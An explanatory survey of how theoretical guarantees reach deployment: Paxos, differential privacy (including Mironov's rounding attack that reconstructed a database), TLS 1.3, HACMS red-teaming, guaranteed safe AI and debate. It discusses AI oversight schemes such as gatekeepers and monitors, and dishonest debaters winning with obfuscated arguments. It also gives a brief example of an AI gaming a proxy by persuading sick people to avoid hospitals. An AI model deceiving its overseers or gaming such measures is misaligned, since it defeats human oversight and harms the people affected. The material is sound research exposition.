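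The engineers also had to let computers join and leave the group, and they found no published proof that covered the details. After enough small extensions like these, they were running what they called "an unproven protocol", so they relied on testing instead. A simulator put the system through random crashes, lost messages and damaged files, and could replay any run that failed. The engineers left some known bugs in the code to check that the simulator would find them. Running on several hundred machines, the simulator also found new bugs, some only after weeks of simulated time.

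A system that survives faults can also hide them. The engineers once started a group of five and misspelled one computer's name. Everything seemed to work, but the group could survive only one crash instead of two.

Chubby lost data twice in more than 100 machine-years of use, first 15 hours' worth and then about 30 minutes' worth. Operators' mistakes during upgrades, not the protocol, caused both losses. The new database handled up to 3.7 times as many operations per second as the old one.

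Chandra and colleagues blamed their field for much of the difficulty. They argued that compiler writers had good tools soon after the theory was settled, while builders of fault-tolerant systems had to collect ideas from scattered papers. Later work has made this easier. Van Renesse's *Paxos Made Moderately Complex* sets out the full protocol for programmers, and the designers of Raft, a rival protocol, made ease of understanding their main goal.

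### Noise with gaps in it

Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced differential privacy in 2006, as a way to publish statistics about a group without revealing much about anyone in it. Take two databases that differ only in one person's record. A method of answering questions is ε-differentially private if, for every set of possible answers,

probability of such an answer from one database ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × its probability from the other

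To publish how many people in a town have diabetes, you can add random noise x to the count, with probability proportional to e<sup>−ε|x|</sup>. Including one person's data changes the true count by at most 1, so it changes the probability of any published answer by at most a factor of e<sup>ε</sup>, or about 10.5% if ε is 0.1. The ε values of separate answers add up, so whoever holds the data sets a limit on the total, called the privacy budget.

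Even large noise can fail to protect people. If the noise is always an even number and the published answer is 107, the true count must be odd. Mironov (2012), in *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy*, showed that ordinary computer arithmetic has a subtler version of this problem.

A program typically makes the noise by picking a random fraction, taking its logarithm and multiplying by a constant. It stores each result in only 64 bits, so it has to round, and it never produces some of the numbers it could store. Which numbers are missing depends on the true count. With ε at 1/3, the answer 1.5 + 2 × 2<sup>−52</sup> can occur if the true count is 1 but not if it is 0, while 1.5 + 3 × 2<sup>−52</sup>, which differs from it in the sixteenth decimal place, can occur if the count is 0 but not if it is 1.

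More noise doesn't help much. With ε at one millionth, which should reveal practically nothing, a single answer still ruled out one of two neighbouring counts almost 40% of the time. Mironov used this to copy a whole database by querying how many records started with each character, ruling out wrong counts until one was left, and then moving on to the next character. The attack recovered 18,000 records in fewer than 1,000 queries, with a total ε below one millionth. All four general-purpose systems that Mironov examined were vulnerable to this kind of attack, even though some of their designers had worked hard to block other leaks.

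Trying to repair this by rounding the noise before adding it can make the problem worse. If the noise is always a multiple of 2<sup>−32</sup> and two databases have true answers that differ by 2<sup>−33</sup>, they can never produce the same published answer, so one answer reveals which database it came from. Mironov's repair rounds after adding the noise, to a grid about as coarse as the noise itself. Both databases can then produce the same answers, and Mironov proved that this version is private on a real computer whose arithmetic follows the usual rounding rules. Rounding adds some error, but less than the scale of the noise.

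Programmers were slow to apply the lesson. In *Are We There Yet?*, Jin, McMurtry and colleagues (2021) carried out a similar attack on another common kind of noise, including in AI models trained with differential privacy. Desfontaines (2023) listed one library whose developers had fixed the problem, one with a fix for only one kind of noise, and one that its developers had abandoned without fixing.

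### The privacy budget of the 2020 census

The US Census Bureau chose differential privacy for the 2020 census after its staff showed they could reconstruct individual records from the 2010 tables. The Bureau used whole-number noise, which is immune to Mironov's attack, but had more trouble choosing ε.

A trial version in April 2021 had a total ε of 12.2 for the data that states use to draw voting districts. Data users complained that it was too inaccurate, and in June the Bureau settled on 19.61, of which 17.14 was for data about people and the rest for housing. Since e<sup>17.14</sup> is about 28 million, the guarantee is weak if taken literally. Someone who put the odds at one to a million that you had answered a question in a certain way could, in principle, end up with odds of 28 to one. The Bureau's defenders reply that this is a worst case. The budget covers many tables at six geographic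 levels, and no single table uses much of it.

The Bureau also published some figures without noise, such as each state's population, because they are used to allocate seats in Congress. It adjusted the noisy tables so that no place had a negative number of residents, which tended to make very small groups look larger than they were.

Some privacy researchers thought that such a large ε gave too weak a privacy guarantee. The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper, however, thought the noise was unnecessary, because in their view the Bureau's reconstruction experiment had done little better than guessing. Alabama sued to stop the Bureau from adding noise and later dropped the case.

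On 4 June 2026 the Commerce Department, which oversees the Bureau, banned adding noise to its statistics. The order took effect immediately and without public comment, according to Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026). The Bureau now has to publish coarser figures or leave some out. The Census Project's *STANDARD DEVIATIONS* (2026) reports that the Bureau interprets the ban as also covering data swapping, an older method that exchanges records between places. APDU, an association of data users, reports in *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026) that by August the order had delayed the American Community Survey indefinitely.

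Johnson and Bowen, in *Commerce’s Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, point out that the order moves the Bureau back towards its 1980 standards, which the Bureau had called insufficient after simulating attacks on its data. Nobody had found a mistake in the mathematics, but the theorem doesn't determine what ε should be or how much accuracy a country should give up for privacy. The Bureau never got its users to agree on either question. A later administration could reverse the order before the 2030 census.

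### Breaking a standard before its release

For twenty years, TLS's designers released each version and then patched it when attacks appeared, such as the padding attacks on CBC mode. For TLS 1.3, they let researchers attack the drafts. The working group published 28 drafts between 2014 and 2018, and several research teams tried to prove parts of the protocol secure or insecure while the designers could still change it.

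One of the flaws they caught would have let an attacker impersonate a client, as Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* mentions. Cas Cremers, Marko Horvat, Sam Scott and Thyla van der Merwe found it in 2016 with a tool that searches a model of a protocol for attacks. Two parties who have connected before can resume with a shared key, without showing certificates again. A proposed addition let the server ask the client to prove its identity later, which the client would do by signing a summary of the messages so far.

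Suppose Alice connects to a malicious site, and the site connects to Alice's bank. The site can arrange for both resumed connections to contain the same messages, although their keys differ. If the bank then asks for proof of identity, the site passes the request to Alice, who signs the summary. Her signature is also valid for the bank, which then accepts the site as Alice. The designers changed the next draft so that the signature also depends on the key. A tool that tries combinations of features was useful because the attack needed a combination of features that were each fine alone.

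The designers removed many old options, including one that some banks used to decrypt and inspect traffic on their own networks, and the banks objected. They kept an option for sending data in the first message, which saves time, but the standard warns that an attacker may be able to resend that data.

The last obstacle, which proofs could not help with, was that some firewalls and similar equipment dropped connections they didn't recognise. In 2017 the designers therefore disguised the opening messages of TLS 1.3 as a resumed TLS 1.2 connection. The standard came out in August 2018, and browsers adopted it quickly. Drucker and Gueron published their reflection attack on it a few months after its release.

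People adopted the design much more readily than the verified program that went with it. Researchers spent ten years on miTLS, a verified implementation of TLS, but few people use it. According to A Strange Attractor, one reason is that programs written for OpenSSL, the popular unverified library, would need rewriting to work with miTLS.

### Six weeks to hack a helicopter

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a programme called HACMS from 2012 to 2017 to find out whether verified software could keep hackers out of vehicles. A Red Team of professional attackers had six weeks with each vehicle, its documents and its source code. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) explains that physical attacks were against the rules and that everyone assumed the hardware was correct.

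In the first round, before anyone had improved the software, the Red Team found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They took over a small quadcopter in flight by telling it to ignore its operator and then crashing the operator's computer.

The defenders then rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code. They proved that it never misuses its memory, that it ignores any message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials, and that it eventually acts on every valid message that reaches it. An attacker can still stop messages from reaching it by jamming the radio. They did not try to prove that it flies correctly. The new version at first lacked about a fifth of the old one's GPS navigation. The Red Team spent another six weeks on it and could not break in.

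In the next, harder test, the defenders put ordinary, unverified camera software on the quadcopter and used seL4 to isolate it from everything else. They gave the Red Team full control of the camera's side, as if an attacker had already broken in. The Red Team destroyed the camera software during a flight but could not break out of the camera's side or disturb the flying. Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter big enough for two pilots, got a similar design and also passed. DARPA's *HACMS* reports that the team later repeated the attack with two test pilots on board, who noticed no difference in how the helicopter flew.

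DARPA also writes that the system "has yet to be successfully hacked". The Red Team's account, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), credits the defenders with unprecedented security against many important kinds of attack, but reports that vulnerabilities remained at the end. One aircraft could leave the area its software was supposed to keep it in, because the specification didn't match what people wanted. The Red Team could make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles, because its designers had modelled its braking badly. Radio communications also had weaknesses, but the programme had mostly declared those out of scope. Some users also thought the tools guaranteed more than they did.

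The two accounts may not strictly contradict each other, since Draper Laboratory doesn't name the aircraft. But an attacker would want a drone to leave its permitted area, so DARPA's sentence is too favourable to the programme. HACMS is also the weakest of the four examples of wide use. DARPA has applied the programme's tools to satellites and self-driving trucks, but seL4 still seems to run in only a few safety-critical products.

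### What the four have in common

All four had a goal that stayed the same while people changed almost everything else. The 2006 definition of differential privacy stayed the same through Mironov's attack and the repair, and Paxos groups still have to agree on one entry at a time. A stable goal can't be enough for wide use, because the goals of the VCG auction haven't changed since the 1970s either, and it did not reach wide use. A stable goal can also be wrong, like the rule that was supposed to keep the aircraft in its area.

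Early contact between theorists and implementers seems to save time, but it isn't essential. TLS 1.3 and HACMS had it from the start, while Paxos and differential privacy succeeded without it, after programmers had run into the gaps themselves. A conversation with someone who had implemented Bluetooth might have alerted Lindell to the missing coordinate. But Cryspen employed both the people who wrote the proofs and the people who wrote the code, and libcrux still had a proof that nobody had checked.

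A narrow guarantee probably matters more. Paxos guarantees that the computers won't disagree, but not that they will reach a decision if too many of them keep crashing. With seL4, a hacked camera can't interfere with the steering, but the camera itself may be useless. The designers of the American incentive auction made a similar choice when they gave up VCG's guarantee of an efficient result. Narrowness isn't enough, though, since the theorem about bubble sort is narrower than most. The guarantee also has to be worth having when other things go wrong.

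The clearest difference between the successes and the failures is that the successes had customers with problems they couldn't ignore. Google had a database with a history of bugs, the Census Bureau has a legal duty of confidentiality, browser makers had endured years of emergency patches, and the military had watched someone hijack its quadcopter in mid-air. Nobody had as pressing a need for ExpressOS, or for multiplication algorithms that only help with numbers too long to write down. This explanation is partly circular, because anything in wide use has users by definition. Demand also isn't enough when the underlying assumptions are false, as they were for multilinear maps, which cryptographers badly wanted.

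Google's engineers described their version of Paxos nine years after it was published, and the 2020 census used differential privacy 14 years after it was introduced. Vickrey's auction is much older than either, so time alone doesn't seem to help much. Time helped where people used it to run, attack and repair the systems.

### Why famous cases can't give a failure rate

These four cases were chosen because they are famous, as were most of the failures they are compared with. They can show how a guarantee gets lost or survives, but not how often either happens. To estimate that, someone would have to list theoretical proposals from, say, 2006, without regard to how they turned out, and then find out what happened to each. Even the five shared factors are suspect, because it is easy to find things in common among four successes after the fact.

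It can also be hard to find out whether a system is in use and whether it worked. In Halfspace's *What's in production?* (2020), the software engineer Jeremy Kun describes being told several times that a feature had been running for months, then finding that nobody had ever switched it on. Kun and a colleague also spent half a year on a machine-learning system for spotting anomalies, which missed 30% of them and raised hundreds of alerts. Kun fixed the underlying bugs in about a week and removed the system, but more than a year later a senior manager praised the system as a great success.

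Kun suspects that theorists' claims about applications are often like this. One optimisation expert told Kun that he had never heard of a realistic use for semidefinite programming, a celebrated method that many papers describe as practical. This is one engineer's experience, and Kun's scepticism was sometimes wrong. Kun asked publicly who really used SAT solvers and got many more good answers than expected, so people overlook successes as well as failures. Kun had also heard that most of the software behind secure web connections had been verified and was running in Firefox, and asked readers to confirm it. This was half true, because Firefox uses HACL*, a verified cryptography library, but the TLS code around it is unverified.

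## What would stand between a mathematical safety guarantee for AI and a deployed system?

The HACMS team proved that its quadcopter ignores malformed messages, but did not try to prove that it flies correctly. Dalrymple and colleagues want the more ambitious kind of statement for AI, a limit on the chance that a system does harm in the world. They call their approach guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts:

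- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the things around it.
- A safety specification states which of those effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or at least a reliable upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The AI itself can remain a black box. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that describing the world may be easier than understanding the AI, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays it well.

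### A controller for a power grid

Grid operators have to match supply and demand from minute to minute without overloading any line. Nora Ammann directs a British research programme on mathematical guarantees for AI. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, a statement of its aims from May 2026, lists grid balancing among the tasks where trustworthy automation could be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. Her plans and those of Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a procedure like this:

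1. Engineers write the world model. It contains the equations for how power flows, the range of possible demand and weather, and the chance of each line failing. Where nobody can give odds, for example on how factories will respond to high prices, the model lists the possibilities and the proof has to cover all of them.
2. The operator, the regulator and the public agree on a specification. It might require that every line stays below its limit, and that the controller adds at most one in a million to the daily chance of a blackout, compared with doing nothing.
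3. An AI system trains a neural network to control the grid and also produces a certificate, a mathematical object that makes the proof easier.
4. The verifier checks the certificate.
5. While the controller runs, a monitor compares readings from the grid with the world model. If they disagree, a simpler backup controller takes over, since nobody can safely leave a grid without control.
6. The guarantee expires after a fixed period, and the operator has to renew it.

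The certificate can be a function that gives every state of the grid a danger score. Suppose blackouts happen only at scores of 100 or more. If the grid starts below 100, and no combination of weather, demand and controller action in the model can raise a score below 100 to 100 or more in one step, the grid never blacks out in the model. The verifier only has to check single steps rather than every possible future.

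Another version allows for chance. The score can't be negative, and it may sometimes rise but never on average. If a grid starts at score s, the probability that it ever reaches 100 is at most s/100, so a starting score of 0.0001 keeps the risk within the required one in a million.

Finding such a function is usually much harder than checking it. Ammann concedes that an ordinary written-out proof that a neural network keeps a grid stable may not be tractable, so she favours training another neural network to act as the danger score.

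### When the world model is wrong

Suppose the verifier proves that the risk is one in a million, but there is a one-in-a-hundred chance that the world model is wrong in a way that matters. Then

total risk = 0.99 × 1/1,000,000 + 0.01 × risk if the model is wrong

| Risk if the model is wrong | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Certain harm | About 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 10 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 91,000 |

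Improving the proof to one in a billion would hardly change these totals. To reduce the middle total to two in a million, the engineers would have to cut the chance of a serious mistake in the model from one in 100 to one in 100,000.

It can be easy to assume wrongly that failures are independent. Suppose either of two power lines can supply a city, and each fails one day in a thousand. If the failures are independent, both lines fail together one day in a million. But if all the failures come from storms that bring down both lines, the city loses power one day in a thousand. Every step of the proof is still valid, but its assumption of independence is false. Dalrymple and colleagues multiply probabilities in the same way to show how engineers can get strong bounds from redundant parts, and they state that the failures must be independent.

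They also give a rule for errors that can occur at any time. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>

A controller that acts every five minutes takes 105,120 steps a year. Even if ε is one in a million, the rule guarantees only about a 90% chance of a safe year. The figure for a single day is 99.97%, which compounds to the same 90% over 365 days. Renewing the guarantee every day therefore helps only if somebody finds and corrects errors in the model before each renewal. The monitor must likewise notice the error before the harm occurs, and the backup controller mustn't depend on the same mistaken assumption.

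Engineers can guard against errors in their model of the world by having it allow for more possibilities. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this for human behaviour, which nobody can predict precisely. But a model that allows for any human behaviour includes the possibility that every household turns on its oven at the same moment, and perhaps no power grid controller can be proved safe against that. Engineers have to exclude some possibilities to get a useful guarantee, and each exclusion could be a mistake.

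### What harm would have to mean

Engineers can write much of a power grid's specification as inequalities, such as keeping every line below its limit. But shutting off the power would also satisfy those limits, so the specification has to require that customers get electricity. Somebody then has to decide whether the controller may cut off one town to save a region. The comparison with doing nothing also needs a definition. Almost every controller would pass if it means leaving the grid without any control, while a comparison with today's human operators would be much stricter.

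The specification for a general-purpose AI system might have to define harm. The definition would have to state who can be harmed, what baseline harm is measured against, how far into the future to look, and whether the AI caused the harm if a person chose to act on its advice. Researchers have proposed formal definitions of harm and causation, but Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that neither is easy to formalise in general.

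One of their examples is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on facts about the world. Recommending penicillin may be fine for one patient and fatal for another who is allergic to it. The developer could instead require that the chatbot never gives advice it believes to be harmful, but a verifier would then need a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs. People also disagree in borderline cases about whether anyone was harmed.

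A developer might replace harm with something easier to measure, such as how many users go to hospital. That could work until a system starts optimising the number, since it could also reduce hospital visits by persuading sick people to stay at home. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. To limit the problem, Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that pushing the number further earns no reward. They also suggest using AI to find cases where two drafts of a specification give different answers, which people could then settle.

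### How large a network can a verifier handle?

A neural network mostly multiplies numbers by its parameters, also called weights, and adds the results. Between these operations, many networks apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged.

A verifier can prove that a tiny network computing ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) never outputs more than 1 when x is between −1 and 1. It first finds limits for each term separately. Both are between 0 and 1, which only shows that the sum is at most 2. The verifier then splits the problem by the sign of x. If x is positive or zero, ReLU(−x) is 0, and if x is negative, ReLU(x) is 0, so the sum is at most 1 in both cases. In a larger network, every ReLU whose input could have either sign may need a split, so 300 of them could mean 2<sup>300</sup> cases. Good verifiers usually avoid most of these cases by finding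 tighter limits.

Researchers compare such tools in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 13 tools settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The tools had to determine whether small changes to an image could change the label VGG-16 gave it. VGG-16 was also the largest network a year earlier, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

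Transformers, the usual design for language models, are harder to verify. The networks in the competition's vision transformer benchmark have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and label about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than two million times as many.

The tools have improved a great deal on small networks. One set of 186 problems concerns networks of 300 neurons that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Early tools took days on some problems and never finished others. In 2026, three tools solved all of them, with a limit of just under two minutes per problem.

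Verification also becomes harder as the guarantee gets stronger. One image classifier, trained to be easy to verify, labelled 84% of test images correctly. For only 66% of the test images could a verifier prove that the label would stay correct if every colour value changed by up to 2 on a scale of 255. A network of the same design, trained for changes of up to 8, labelled 57% of the unaltered images correctly, and the verifier could prove that the label would stay correct under those changes for 35%. Across six networks of this kind, 2,994 of 60,000 verification problems remained unsolved after 1,000 seconds each.

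The verifiers have bugs too. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The organisers want every tool to eventually produce a proof that a separate program can check. Rounding is another problem, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but the computers that run the networks round their results.

One of the competition's benchmarks covers a small part of the power-grid problem. Its networks have 4,000 to 680,000 parameters and choose generator settings for a given demand. The task is to prove that, whenever demand is close to one known case, the settings balance the power and respect the limits on lines, generators and voltages, within some tolerance. Such a proof covers a single moment, not how the grid behaves over time. The benchmark's designers also note that their variations in demand don't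 exactly match physical laws. Still, current tools can at least attempt to verify networks of this size, which they can't yet do for large language models.

### Weights, outputs and surrounding software

The competition's proofs are about a network's weights and cover everything the network does with a certain range of inputs. For language, even the range is hard to describe. One benchmark tests whether a classifier recognises, for example, when someone asks whether they are talking to a robot. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the proof covers only the small network, with about 4,000 parameters, that reads those numbers. The researchers generated many rewordings of each sentence and drew the smallest box around the resulting numbers. A proof covers everything in the box, including points that correspond to no sentence, but a rewording the researchers didn't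 generate may be outside it.

In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, described a way to avoid verifying a network's weights. His team trained a network to add numbers, used an automated method to extract its algorithm as Python code, and proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, not only those used in training. The developer could then use the code in place of the network. Tegmark called this a toy example, and it is unclear whether a large language model contains anything that people could extract as a short program.

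A developer can instead prove things about each output. In this design, an AI system of any size proposes a schedule for the grid's generators, and a verifier checks the schedule against the world model before anyone uses it. Claude's compression library is a software example, since nobody had to understand Claude to check the library's proof. This works when people can specify what a good output is. Most of what people ask chatbots for, such as advice about a job, has no such specification.

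Proofs about the software around an AI system require even less knowledge of the AI. The kind of software that confined the hacked camera in HACMS could keep an AI system away from files or networks it has no permission to use. A proof about that software would cover what the system can access, but not how it uses that access. For example, an AI that is allowed to send messages to an engineer could still persuade the engineer to do something dangerous.

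### Dickson's objections and the replies

In 2023 Tegmark and Steve Omohundro wrote that proofs could protect people from dangers such as engineered viruses and AI systems that escape human control. Under their plan, DNA-synthesis machines, drones and AI chips would not operate without a proof of safety. The following year, Andrew Dickson made five objections to the plan and to guaranteed safe AI.

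The most basic objection is that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. Engineers used formal methods to check the design of a landing system on the Perseverance Mars rover, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, mostly for reasons other than software.

Dickson also thinks the worst dangers are too complex to model. He argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a living cell covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell. Even a perfect simulation would need data about its starting state, and Google researchers produced 1.4 petabytes of data when they mapped a millionth of a human brain.

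Dickson accepted that AI would get better at proving theorems, but expected that only very advanced AI would help with modelling, and that by then a guarantee would come too late. Finally, a person who receives a proof about a machine can't easily tell whether it describes the machine in front of them. If they are using a chatbot over the internet, they can't inspect the machine at all.

Omohundro replied that he agreed with most of the specific points but drew different conclusions, some of which he had set out with Ben Goldhaber, another co-author of the guaranteed-safe-AI paper. He argued that people can design new systems to be verifiable, so they don't have to verify arbitrary ones. Physicists already have equations that cover everyday phenomena, and engineers have more practical models of materials, fluids and circuits. He also cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems as well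 as people with doctorates by 2026.

That forecast was too cautious. In November 2026, several independent checkers accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge had found with Claude, a result far beyond doctoral work. But the forecast was about proving statements, where Dickson had also expected progress. AI has made it much easier to prove a precise statement about a model. There is less evidence that it can supply a correct model of a human body or an agreed definition of harm.

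The two sides are partly discussing different guarantees about DNA. One of the easier projects in Dalrymple and colleagues' paper is a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Engineers would need a list of forbidden sequences and a way to recognise them, but they wouldn't have to simulate a body. The machine would be useful, but its guarantee wouldn't cover a dangerous virus missing from the list. The paper also proposes a more ambitious system that would judge the risk of any sequence, and Dickson's objection to that seems right. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, compared the required biology to a thousand years of progress. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to write verified software but doesn't think it can replace other work on AI safety.

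Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the claim that the world is too complex to model by arguing that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so good enough models must be possible. But a guarantee has to cover every plan an attacker might try, when the attacker needs only one that works. The AI's knowledge may also be in a form that people can't read or check.

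Their better answer is that every method of making AI safe depends on beliefs about the world that could be false, and a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. The seL4 developers defend their list of assumptions in the same way. This is a good argument for writing a model down, but doing so doesn't make a one-in-a-million figure more accurate.

Tegmark and Omohundro propose identifying the machine with hardware that detects tampering and erases its secret keys. Ammann agrees that this problem is unsolved. She wants further research on how to check that a proof belongs to a particular system, including when the system's owner won't reveal the details.

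### The Safeguarded AI programme

The main public attempt to build guaranteed safe AI has been Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its first director, Dalrymple, published a plan in early 2024 with separate areas for mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. ARIA would show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, such as running power grids, and use the results to help persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", a system that lets an AI's output through only if it passes verification.

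In November 2025, Dalrymple stopped the competition to choose a machine-learning team shortly before applications closed. He explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. AI companies' models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to the mathematical tools.

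ARIA later cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems and chose cybersecurity as the main application. According to the programme's website, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA also made this change because the plan had assumed that developers might not make dangerous AI openly available, which ARIA now considers false. A gatekeeper on one company's model does little to stop someone who can download a similar model without one. Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser.

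The new thesis of May 2026 repeats the point about rapid progress and adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. Ammann therefore wants the programme to make society more resilient, starting with verified software for critical systems. A funding call that closed in July offered money to teams that would build and verify such software and to teams that would attack it.

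None of these reasons is that guaranteed safe AI turned out to be impossible. The loss of the hoped-for agreement is an adoption gap, and would have hurt the plan even if every proof had worked. Dalrymple said ARIA moved from power grids to software because he expected AI to change society sooner than he had thought, and projects in information technology produce results faster. HACMS had also shown that verified software could resist attack. Ammann's doubts about a written-out proof for a grid controller are consistent with another explanation, that grids were too hard to model.

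The programme's history is therefore little evidence of whether anyone could guarantee the safety of an AI-run grid. ARIA let the first round of projects on physical systems continue, including one on medicine supply chains, but cancelled the round that might have put such guarantees to a harder test. Ammann still lists grids among the possible uses. The programme ends in late 2027, and she hasn't decided whether to open another call for applications before then.

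## Where would debate and other theory-led training methods be likely to fail in practice?

Guaranteed safe AI mostly builds proofs around an already trained system. Other theorists look for a training procedure that would produce an aligned system. They have proved theorems about some of these procedures, and researchers can now test some of the theorems' premises on real models and people.

In 2021 Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research compared three levels of capability. The highest is what a developer can reach by making a system as capable as possible and ignoring alignment. The second is the best that known alignment methods could achieve in theory, and the lowest is what they would achieve in practice. Shlegeris thought the gap between the first two exists because most of these methods restrict an AI to reasoning that people can follow in small steps, and some of the most powerful concepts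 may not break down that way.

Shlegeris put several obstacles into the second gap. Human feedback is hard to collect and needs constant quality control. The best way to build powerful AI may not fit the method. The method may also need answers that are too hard to compute, such as whether any input would make a system misbehave. Some commenters thought the last two obstacles belong in the first gap, because they limit a method however well engineers apply it. Shlegeris had grouped them with the practical problems to argue that the known methods might fall short even if all these obstacles disappeared.

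The commenters' way of sorting seems more useful. Debate is the best-developed of these methods. Its main problem at first looked like a practical one, with debaters running out of computing power, but progress on it required new theorems.

### Counting primes by argument

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training two AI systems to argue for different answers to a question while a human decides who wins. They hoped this would let people supervise systems far more capable than themselves, much as a beginner can tell who won a game between two Go masters by counting the score.

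The debate theorem replaces the human judge with a program that can do only a polynomial amount of work. If both debaters play optimally, this judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps. With a single AI that shows its answer, the same judge can decide only problems in NP, the class of problems whose answers are easy to check.

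Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 primes below a million, which is two too many. The rules also make her state how many are in each half of the range. Her two numbers have to add up to 78,500, so at least one of them is wrong, and Bob points to a wrong one. Alice then has to split that half in the same way. After 20 rounds the range contains only one number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge needs only 20 additions and one easy test to catch an error in a count covering a million numbers.

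For all numbers of up to 100 digits, the debate would take only 333 rounds. But Bob has to know which half contains the mistake, and no computer could count that many primes. The theorem still covers this case because it assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power. It also assumes that they play perfectly and that the judge gets the final check right.

Irving and colleagues presented the theorem as an analogy. They wrote that debate in practice also depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and that only experiments can show where this is true.

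### Flaws that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a problem found in experiments where people debated physics questions before a human judge. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument out of plausible steps, a few of them false, without knowing which ones. The honest debater knew that the conclusion was wrong but couldn't find the mistake either. If one step in a thousand is false, an honest opponent can say only that any particular step has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. A dishonest opponent can say the same about every step of a correct argument, so the judge can't tell the flawed argument from the correct one.

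Barnes and Christiano call these obfuscated arguments. They give the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is very hard to factor. Fast tests can show that it isn't prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater who wants to deny this picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these statements is false, but would have to factor the number to know which. (Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this particular trick to work, since a judge could learn that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. The physics arguments had no such giveaway.)

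Researchers studying debate concluded that if the debaters have limited computing power, the conclusions a judge can trust are roughly those the debaters could have checked in full. The theorem behind debate assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, which real debaters lack. In experiments, ordinary people were able to exploit this gap between the model and practice.

### Three repairs

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed the need for the honest debater to have unlimited computing power. A polynomial amount is enough, even against an opponent with unlimited power. In the simplest version, Alice writes out her whole argument in steps small enough for a person to judge, Bob points to a step he considers wrong, and a human checks only that step. The number of human judgements therefore stays the same however long the argument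 is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also formalised one of their main theorems in Lean.

The drawback is that a complete argument has to exist and Alice has to be able to write it down. Barnes and Christiano had already pointed out that experts are often right to be 90% sure of something from long experience, even when they can't give a layperson a step-by-step argument for it. An AI that has learned from millions of examples may be in the same position. Even an argument that qualifies as efficient under the theorem might be far too long to write, because a polynomial can be very large.

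The second repair, from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), lets Alice leave most of the argument unwritten. She breaks her claim into smaller claims, and Bob gives each one a probability. Alice then picks one probability and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. Suppose her argument has 100 steps that must all be right, and one is wrong, but neither debater knows which. Bob gives each step a 99% chance of being right. If mistakes are independent, the whole argument has about a 37% chance of being right. Alice can't improve on Bob's probabilities because she doesn't know where the flaw is either, so she loses, whereas under the old rules Bob would have had to find the flaw.

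A correct argument of the same shape can also lose, because the protocol can't distinguish it from a false one. The guarantee that an honest Alice can win therefore covers only claims with at least one stable argument, whose conclusion still holds if the probabilities of its steps change slightly. The protocol rejects true claims that have only unstable arguments, which reduces its usefulness without making it less safe.

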